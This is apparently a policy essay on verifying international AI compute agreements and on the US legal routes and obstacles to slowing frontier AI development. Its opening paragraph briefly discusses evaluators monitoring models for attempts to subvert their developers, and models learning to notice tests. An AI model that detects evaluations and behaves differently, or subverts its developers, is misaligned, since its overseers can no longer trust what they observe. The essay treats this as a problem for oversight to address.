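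More realistic tests help, but each generation of models may get better at noticing them. Embedded evaluators can also read records of what a model did during training and ordinary work, which outside testers who receive only the finished model cannot see. At OpenAI, METR will sample a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Apollo will look for signs that models tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A model may suspect that someone is watching its ordinary work too, but it would have to behave well there for months, across tasks that nobody designed as tests.

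## Checking compliance between states

When states check each other, the government under inspection may want a violation to succeed. It can order suppliers to falsify invoices, put a secret project on a military base and imprison an engineer who talks to inspectors.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes, as a worst case, that the inspected state conspires with all its companies to hide violations and that the inspecting state conspires with its own companies to steal model weights, code and training data. The inspectors therefore need good evidence of compliance but must learn almost nothing else.

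Checking compliance is easier because a state that stays in an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret, so a single detection can ruin the attempt. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state values the gain at 10 and the loss at 50, any chance of detection above 20 percent should deter it. But the loss depends on how other governments respond, which no monitoring device can determine.

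Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the networks between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer, once fully built, to verify compliance without the others. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. But a government could weaken several layers at once, for example by staffing a secret site with loyal people and keeping it off the network, so the true figure would be lower.

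### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors can count new chips most easily where they are made, because so few factories make them. Under a chip registry, inspectors at TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC would record the serial number of every finished AI chip, and the manufacturers would ship only to licensed buyers. Owners would report each sale, move or repair. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips.

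A registry would record where each chip should be and who is buying how many. Manufacturers already keep most of the necessary sales records, but no international registry exists. A government could evade the registry by reporting working chips as broken. If 3 percent of 40 million chips failed each year, owners would write off 1.2 million, and working chips could be included in that total. To prevent this, owners would have to hand over dead chips or destroy them in front of inspectors.

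Location checks can show that a chip is still in the area its owner declared. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds of the request means the key is at most 200 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. This method gives only a rough location. The UN brief lists coarse or fine location among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

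Chips sold before the registry began are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at short notice). Governments would then move the chips into fewer, monitored buildings.

### Finding data centres

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore uses about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images show the substations, power lines and cooling equipment that such a load requires, and infrared images may show the waste heat. Utilities' records can help confirm the load if inspectors can trust them.

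These methods are ready now and reveal little that rival states do not already collect. They can show that a building uses a lot of electricity, but not what its computers are doing. A government could also hide the load beside an aluminium smelter, or underground near a hydroelectric dam. If it split 100,000 chips among ten sites, each site would use 14 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

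Inspectors can use power meters inside a declared data centre to estimate how much computing it could have done with the electricity it used, then check whether the declared jobs account for that much computing. But they need to know how efficiently those jobs could have run. If a company declares a job at 40 percent utilisation but actually ran it at 50 percent, the job needed only four fifths of the declared chip time, and the company could have used the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

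### Sampling the work of declared chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early design for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a hash of the weights they were processing, and the chips' owner would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the hashes matched the record. They would also track the chip supply so that nobody could keep a large stock outside the system.

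Random sampling makes inspection practical, provided the owner cannot predict which chips will be checked. If 1 percent of chips are misused and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This chance is almost the same for a stock of 100,000 chips as for one of 40 million. If only 0.1 percent are misused, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

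Later designs keep the sampling but mostly avoid relying on a rival's chips to log their own activity honestly.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing between computers. In an optical fibre, a splitter can divert a little of the light to a second device without interrupting the traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that this device record the time of each message, calculate a hash of its contents and sign the result. The inspecting state receives only the hashes and the headers, which are the address labels that accompany the data, while the operator keeps the contents. If inspectors later ask about a message, the operator has to produce contents that match the hash, so it cannot substitute different ones.

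Network taps at the edge of a data centre capture prompts, answers and instructions from staff. They would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps inside it capture the much larger flow of data between chips during training and would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $20 million to $150 million.

Inspectors can use the taps to check whether the observed traffic fits the declared work. A tap between racks misses data that stays within a rack, where chips usually communicate over copper wires. Copper signals can't be split passively, so tapping them would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters. Cankaya expects that manufacturing could not begin for at least a year.

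The operator also needs to know that the tap is not being used to steal secrets. The operator can put its own splitter on the tap's output and see every bit that goes to the inspecting state. Messages hidden in the timing of data or in unused parts of headers are harder to stop. A device at the edge of the data centre could rewrite the headers and even out the timing, but it would have to do so without giving either side a new hidden channel.

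The components are on sale, and stock exchanges already use similar taps for very fast trading. But as of April 2026, Cankaya was still calling for pilots and demonstrations, starting with a data centre that only runs finished models.

### Recomputing sampled work

A matching hash proves that the operator has not changed the record, but the recorded work may still break the rules. In Cankaya's design, inspectors choose entries at random after the operator has committed to all the hashes. The operator enters the stored contents into a sealed group of computers, which repeats the calculation and reports only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether an approved model produced the output. Each side supplies its own simple processors to check the results, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

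Cankaya wants evidence this detailed because total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, cannot show whether a model was approved or what it was used for. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for forbidden work. A system that could detect this should also detect secret training.

*Fides*, an open-source test program, simulates a simpler version of such a check. In the demonstration, a device runs one training step hidden among periods of ordinary inference. A single check has about a 46 percent chance of catching it, and ten checks raise that to more than 99.7 percent. The program uses real cryptography but invented records of chip activity, and its classifier is not built to resist a determined opponent. The demonstration is therefore a good test of the arithmetic but only weak evidence of how the check would perform in a real data centre.

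Recomputation works best if the same calculation always gives the same result, but on large clusters it normally doesn't. In a comment on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, a reader argues that making all software repeatable would slow down honest work so much that companies would move serious projects to unmonitored hardware. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly already train models repeatably with a slowdown of about 5 percent or less. This weakens the objection about speed, but not the reader's other objection that any software update could break repeatability and require new checks.

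Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, may eventually replace the sealed computers. In small tests, producing a proof took about a million times as long as the original calculation. If inspectors required a proof for only one token in a billion, the extra computing would be about 0.1 percent of the total. But the operator might then be able to falsify something like a billion tokens before it could expect to be caught.

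### Making a data centre unsuitable for training

Engineers could modify a data centre so that it runs finished models well but trains new ones very slowly, as an alternative to checking each job. They could remove the fast network between racks and limit the capacity of each rack's remaining connection. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights over that fast network, while serving customers mostly requires sending text.

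Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text. An update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take 10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds to send, or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, often within seconds.

A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. If each rack trained for 30 steps of 10 seconds, then sent a four-terabyte update compressed 150-fold, it would spend 5 minutes computing and about 45 minutes sending the update. Training would slow only tenfold, assuming the method worked across thousands of racks, which nobody has shown publicly.

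Regularly wiping each rack's memory and reloading approved weights would make this harder, because the rack would lose any training progress it had not sent elsewhere. In a first test, Amodo Design, a hardware company that builds verification prototypes, reportedly took about a day to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A variant that keeps long-term storage outside the rack might be much faster.

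With these modifications, inspectors do not need to see any code or customer data. But the data centre could still produce training data for use elsewhere. For example, it could generate attempts for reinforcement learning while a small hidden cluster trained a model on them. Inspectors would therefore still need to monitor the data leaving the building.

### On-chip mechanisms

Attestation could show inspectors which program and weights a chip had loaded. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification layer. The main obstacle between states is trust in the manufacturer. China might suspect that an American chip contained a backdoor for American spies, while the United States might suspect that China had altered the chips it made for itself. Inspectors may also have to replace chips that lack the necessary security. Cankaya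 leaves on-chip features out of the essential parts of his system because new AI hardware takes years to arrive and nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip is free of tampering.

| Method | What it can show | What it reveals to the other side | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where each chip should be | Who buys chips, and how many | Sales records exist; no international registry |
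| Location check | That a chip's key is within a certain distance | Rough location | Possible now or soon |
| Satellites and power data | Large loads and cooling equipment | Little that is new | In use, as a supplement |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits declared work | Headers, times and hashes | Components on sale; pilots needed |
| Recomputation | Whether sampled work matches its record | An agreed answer, if the seal holds | Prototypes |
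| Inference-only modification | That large-scale training would be very slow | Almost nothing | Early tests |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which software and weights ran | Depends on the design | A determined state could get around them |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Contradictions, hidden rooms and unrecorded work | Site layouts and what staff know | Usable now; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Sources, if a state publishes its proof | In use; effect uncertain |

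### Searching for undeclared compute

Sampling declared chips cannot find a secret cluster. To estimate how much a state could do with one, inspectors need an estimate of the world's stock of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of about 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, it would reach about 41 million in December 2026. The true figure could be quite different, because this one is projected from an old forecast.

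If 1.5 percent of that stock is undeclared, about 620,000 H100s are undeclared. If someone brought them together and ran them at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under five days. If the stock were 20 million, the undeclared share would be 300,000 and the same run would take about ten days.

But no single government would control all the undeclared chips. If China owned 15 percent of the world's stock and hid 1.5 percent of its share, it would have about 93,000 undeclared chips, which would need a month for the same run. That is still fast enough to matter if a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is itself dangerous, but too slow to keep up with an unrestricted frontier company.

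Chips are easier to find when they are brought together, because a large cluster uses a lot of electricity. A cluster of 620,000 H100s would use nearly 900 megawatts, and even one of 93,000 would use 130 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a cluster with the same computing power would be easier to hide. A secret project also needs engineers, spare parts and network equipment, which intelligence agencies can look for.

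A state can use its intelligence agencies without the other side's permission, but their findings are hard for anyone else to check. A government that publishes an intercepted message may lose the source. Challenge inspections can back up a secret suspicion with evidence that other states can see, if the inspectors arrive before anyone can move the chips. Whistleblowers face much greater danger than they would in a company audit, because their own government may treat them as spies. They would need a safe way to reach the inspectors, and probably asylum for themselves and their families.

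### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an agreement built around these methods. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips, of which the group estimates they could find 98.5 percent, and move them to licensed data centres that the other government may inspect. Factory auditors would make sure new chips go there too. Inspectors would install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Other countries that control major AI programmes or parts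 of the chip supply would eventually join.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The upper end of that range roughly matches Cankaya's figures for internal taps, so the estimate is reasonable if the equipment works.

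The plan's timetable is demanding. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The agreement starts in the late 2020s, and from the early 2030s the two countries train more capable models under a shared, rising ceiling. In the mid-2030s they stop increasing capability at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly ten years on alignment and other problems. Around 2040 they hand some government functions to AI if they are confident that it is safe.

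Of the 17 pieces of engineering work that the network taps and recomputation require, Amodo Design counted only four as active and judged most of the others not started or not on track, according to *Fides*. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds, however, that even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Amodo's assessment suggests that this effort had barely begun.

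### MIRI's scheme

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, uses similar checks to enforce a halt. It would require gathering existing chips in monitored buildings and tracking new production. The United States and China would sit on an executive council, and each could do its own checks instead of relying on an international agency. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. MIRI proposes reaching the full treaty in stages.

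*Article VII*, a treaty article on chip use from If Anyone Builds It, covers cases in which verification is not yet good enough. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspecting agency could not verify, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that the chips stayed off. The agency could also limit the speed of connections between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training.

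This rule makes MIRI's scheme less dependent on new technology, because an inspector can confirm that a chip is powered off without understanding any code. But it could be very expensive, since companies might have to shut down useful services until monitoring improved. Plan A allows far more training, so its inspectors have to tell permitted models from forbidden ones. Under Plan A, chip production would also keep growing, so any fixed number of hidden chips would become a smaller share of the total.

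### Breakout time

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement suggests a way to decide how much hidden compute is tolerable. Its limits on uranium and centrifuges were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, an interval called the breakout time. For AI, the breakout time would be how long a cheating state needed to get from permitted capabilities to dangerous ones. It has to be longer than the time other states need to notice the cheating, agree on what is happening and stop it.

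Suppose that reaching a dangerous capability took an invented figure of 10²⁸ FLOP for experiments and training. The 620,000 hidden chips would need about 470 days. If the cheating state's methods became three times as efficient each year, it would finish in a little under ten months. If other states detected the project after six months, they would then have less than four months to respond.

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by reducing the number of unmonitored chips, lowering the capabilities that the agreement permits, or preventing a cheating state from obtaining better methods. Lowering permitted capabilities might mean deleting the weights of some existing models. Some advocates of a pause suggest aiming for a breakout time of two or three years, so that even if the estimate were badly wrong, the actual time would probably still be a year.

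The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a better AI model can speed up work on the next one, while enriched uranium does not help to enrich more uranium. AI development may therefore be fastest in its last stage, and nobody knows exactly where that stage ends.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a state using only the 1.5 percent of its compute that it had managed to hide would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement, and would find it hard to use the best legal models for research without being noticed. The estimate is much longer than the few days or weeks needed for one large training run because it covers the whole research effort.

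This conclusion depends on how heavily research relies on chips. If AI labour can replace most experiments, or if the secret project can copy methods developed elsewhere, the decade could shrink a lot. The authors accept that chips and methods will improve until a dangerous model needs only a small computer cluster. Inspectors could then no longer find every project, which is one reason the authors want to finish the work within a decade or two.

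### Limits on AI use and on research

A waiting period is much harder to verify between states than a ceiling on large training runs, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with 400 billion active weights uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a thousand H100s at 10 percent utilisation could produce about 125,000 tokens per second. If each AI agent wrote 50 tokens per second, that would be enough for 2,500 agents running continuously.

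Those chips would need only about 1.4 megawatts, and no satellite could reliably pick them out. They are also less than 1/600 of the 620,000 chips in the earlier example. So a hidden stock too small to train a frontier model could still give a secret laboratory thousands of automated researchers. The laboratory would need a copy of the weights, but one person can carry these on ordinary storage drives.

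Inspectors who judged the purpose of AI sessions on declared chips might see customers' private data, company secrets or military plans. Two governments may also disagree about whether a session improved an AI model or just repaired some software, and they have no shared court to settle the matter. Simple rules for entire buildings, such as allowing only listed models to run there, avoid some of these disputes.

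Limits on research are even harder to check, because a person can have an important idea without using a computer. MIRI's proposed ban on research towards superintelligence would also cover work that would make the treaty impossible to verify, such as developing a way to train powerful models on hardware that inspectors do not track. Interviews and whistleblowers are unlikely to expose a few people with a new idea and a small cluster.

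Plan A requires AI research to be public, so that neither the United States nor China can build a secret lead in methods. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers would then eventually publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware. He wants secrecy, security clearances, and Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter points out that both governments would learn of such a method and could run it in secret. Kokotajlo fears that banning discussion would leave the public less able to judge the danger, but he is open to stricter limits if there is enough political support.

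The disagreement is partly about whether new methods still depend on large experiments. If they do, monitoring big clusters also slows research. Otherwise, publishing a dangerous method makes it available to everyone, while keeping it secret leaves each government guessing what the other has found. Whether or not the method is published, inspectors have no good way to confirm that nobody is working on it.

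### Acting on the evidence

Plan A's supporters call the agreement "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He also thinks the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue even though the chip supply depends on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half of a deal because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to do with that computing.

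Even perfect equipment would leave some ambiguous cases. Cankaya notes that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If inspectors check a million jobs a day and one in a million fails innocently, they will have about one unexplained failure every day. Treating every failure as a violation would wreck the agreement, but cheats would have an excuse if states ignored them all. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for false alarms and agree beforehand on steps that reveal more information until they can identify the cause.

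Plan A is meant to make enforcement depend less on courage in a crisis. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would hold switches that could disable computing power the other had added since the agreement. Governments could also build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. A state that broke the agreement would lose many of the chips it had hoped to use.

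This lowers the reward for leaving and is a better answer than more monitoring alone. Using the switch would still be a political decision, and the other side might retaliate. A rival that controls the switch could also use it in an unrelated dispute, or a third party could hack it. Governments would have strong reasons to resist installing one in systems that their hospitals or armed forces rely on.

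The plan openly assumes that American leaders will make good decisions. It argues that China might agree out of self-interest, because China shares some fears about AI and would prefer an enforced tie to losing the race. Early talks between the two countries have not tested that assumption. The plan also predicts that any agreement will eventually weaken, and it aims to get the useful work done before then.

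The Iran agreement illustrates the critics' point, since the United States withdrew in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits.

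## Legal routes and legal obstacles

No American or European law in force in December 2026 caps the computing power a company may use to make AI models, or stops it from using AI to build AI. A company can still slow down on its own. US antitrust law punishes rivals for agreeing to produce less, but not a single company for deciding to do so alone. Shareholders might object, but Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

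A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses. In early September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and said none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training, but OpenAI alone had decided how long the pause would last.

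### Agreements among companies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which means deciding whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a joint restriction of output, which is illegal per se if it has no other purpose.

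Safety is not a defence under either test. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling against the society without considering whether this was true. Justice Stevens called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and wrote that the rule of reason concerns only a restraint's effect on competition.

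Supporters of a joint slowdown similarly argue that competition pushes developers to build models they cannot control, so developers should agree to compete less. The Court held that such arguments should be made to Congress, because Congress can exempt an industry from the Act.

Companies can still cooperate in many ways. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that sharing information about model flaws, incidents and defences could be treated similarly, but that agreements on release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation carry much more antitrust risk. Developers could therefore probably agree on how to measure pretraining loss, but an agreement not to train any model to a loss below 0.70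 would be far riskier.

Frontier laboratories could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. But a favourable letter would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures from being treated as automatically illegal ("per se" treatment), and from triple damages if they notify the government. The Act would do little to protect an agreement to slow development, because it generally does not cover promises to do less research outside the venture.

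Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might fit better. It lets companies make a voluntary agreement at the government's request and then use it as a defence against antitrust suits, including those under state law. The government must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, which under the Act includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless they renew it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement to prevent AI agents from attacking power grids could plausibly qualify, but only if the administration wanted one.

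The Trump administration has so far shown little interest in granting AI companies an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The companies also disagree among themselves. Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers, while Altman told AP that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

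Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One points out that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another fears that if regulators can weigh safety against competition, they will have to weigh many other social goals too.

The officials are right that most cooperation on safety needs no exemption. But a joint limit on capability is the kind of agreement that the 1978 decision makes legally risky, so the companies have good reason to want legal protection for it.

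Private lawsuits add to the risk. In September plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, but publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of a secret deal. If the plaintiffs win, federal law triples their damages.

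European competition law could also apply. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, notes that the European Commission fined German carmakers for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safety improvement, AI developers would be holding back a risky product, but the case shows that the Commission will punish rivals for agreeing to limit technical progress even if they never discuss prices.

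Companies can lobby together for a legal limit, and obey one, without violating antitrust law. This is a strong argument for having the government set the limit.

### What a president could order

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, but does not name a statute that would allow it. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president signed an order inviting developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety.

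KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. A company that claimed to follow it while secretly ignoring it might face charges of deceiving the public, but one that openly withdrew would break no law. The accord also doesn't protect companies from antitrust suits.

The most promising statute for a compulsory limit is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act provide for an "allotment", the maximum amount of a resource that a company may use for a given purpose. As written, an allotment resembles Dean and Larsen's cap on capabilities research. During the Korean War, officials used the Act to limit how much metal went into consumer goods.

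But they did so because the armed forces needed the metal. The president can control the general civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing serious disruption. A president could argue that the government needs chips to find flaws in critical software. It would be much harder to justify an order that left chips idle or sent them to ordinary customers. Congress also has to renew Title I every few years, which makes it a poor basis for a long slowdown.

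Title VII of the Defense Production Act gives firmer support for disclosure. It allows the government to demand reports and inspect records to administer the Act, and the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. A president could try to use it to collect figures on how companies allocate compute, though companies might object that the figures served no defence programme.

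The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad control over transactions involving foreign property, but only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A Chinese attempt to steal model weights would fit that description, but an American model escaping from an American laboratory mostly would not. The government could point to foreign investors in the laboratories, but a court might doubt that a minority shareholding makes a domestic training run a transaction involving foreign property.

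Recent Supreme Court rulings make it harder to argue that existing laws authorise a cap on computing power. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. *Loper Bright* (2024) told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, even though the act lets the president "regulate" imports. Courts would probably be similarly sceptical of a cap on one of the country's largest industries if it were based on a law about defence supplies or foreign threats.

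Export controls have a clearer legal basis but a narrower reach. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology that leave the United States or are transferred abroad, and technology that companies share with foreign nationals inside the country. The government can therefore keep chips from foreign developers, and could require a licence before a foreign engineer at an American laboratory works with certain training code. It cannot use the Act to limit how much computation an American company uses inside the United States.

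A president who wanted to limit domestic training could still act quickly through contracts, public pressure and a broad reading of the Defense Production Act. Companies might comply without going to court. If one sued, the government would have a reasonable case for reporting requirements but a weak one for a lasting cap on training.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has much broader power, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce and frontier companies sell across state lines. Congress could adopt any of the limits described so far, as long as they don't violate constitutional rights.

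The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's threshold (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

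The bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people, Casar says in a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would do this partly by banning systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or changing their own functions.

These definitions could cover more than the sponsors intend. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, calls a system superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that test. Many existing models can also deceive people. If Congress wants to ban only future systems, it will need narrower wording, especially in a law that carries prison sentences.

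Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted a more measured approach.

An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require testing instead of a pause. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department programme that tests models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine for refusing as $1 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a year of minimum fines would amount to less than 1 percent of revenue, so the bill's effect would depend on officials being willing to impose much larger fines.

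On 25 March 2026, Sanders also introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safety legislation. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the bill would also stop upgrades and restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Such a moratorium would not limit how companies use the chips they have, but it would remove much of the growth in computing power that makes a percentage cap on research looser every year.

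Anthropic has also published proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. His November essay went further, extending risk assessment to training and internal use. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. In his view, the draft did none of what the essay proposes. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he said the draft would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm.

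None of these bills is likely to become law soon, although the November elections, which Common Dreams calls a Democratic landslide, should help those who want stronger rules. Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Donald Trump has two more years in office, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

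Rules on testing and reporting are more likely to pass than a cap. ExecutiveGov reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. Congress could also attach such rules to a defence or spending bill that the president wants to sign. A cap or a pause would probably pass only if Trump changed his mind or another serious accident happened.

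### Speech, property and privacy

Companies would almost certainly challenge a limit in court under the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, and researchers communicate ideas through code and papers. The best reply is that a limit on chip-hours applies regardless of what the code expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing software that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the software did. Courts allow rules of this kind if they serve an important public interest and do not restrict much more speech than necessary. In the 1978 engineers' case, the Supreme Court also refused to let the First Amendment block an otherwise reasonable remedy for an illegal agreement.

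A cap on compute would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. MIRI's proposed ban on research towards superintelligence would be much harder to defend, particularly if it stopped people from discussing or publishing ideas. Forcing companies to publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, could also be challenged, because the First Amendment restricts compelled speech. A rule requiring companies to give factual records to a regulator in confidence would be easier to defend.

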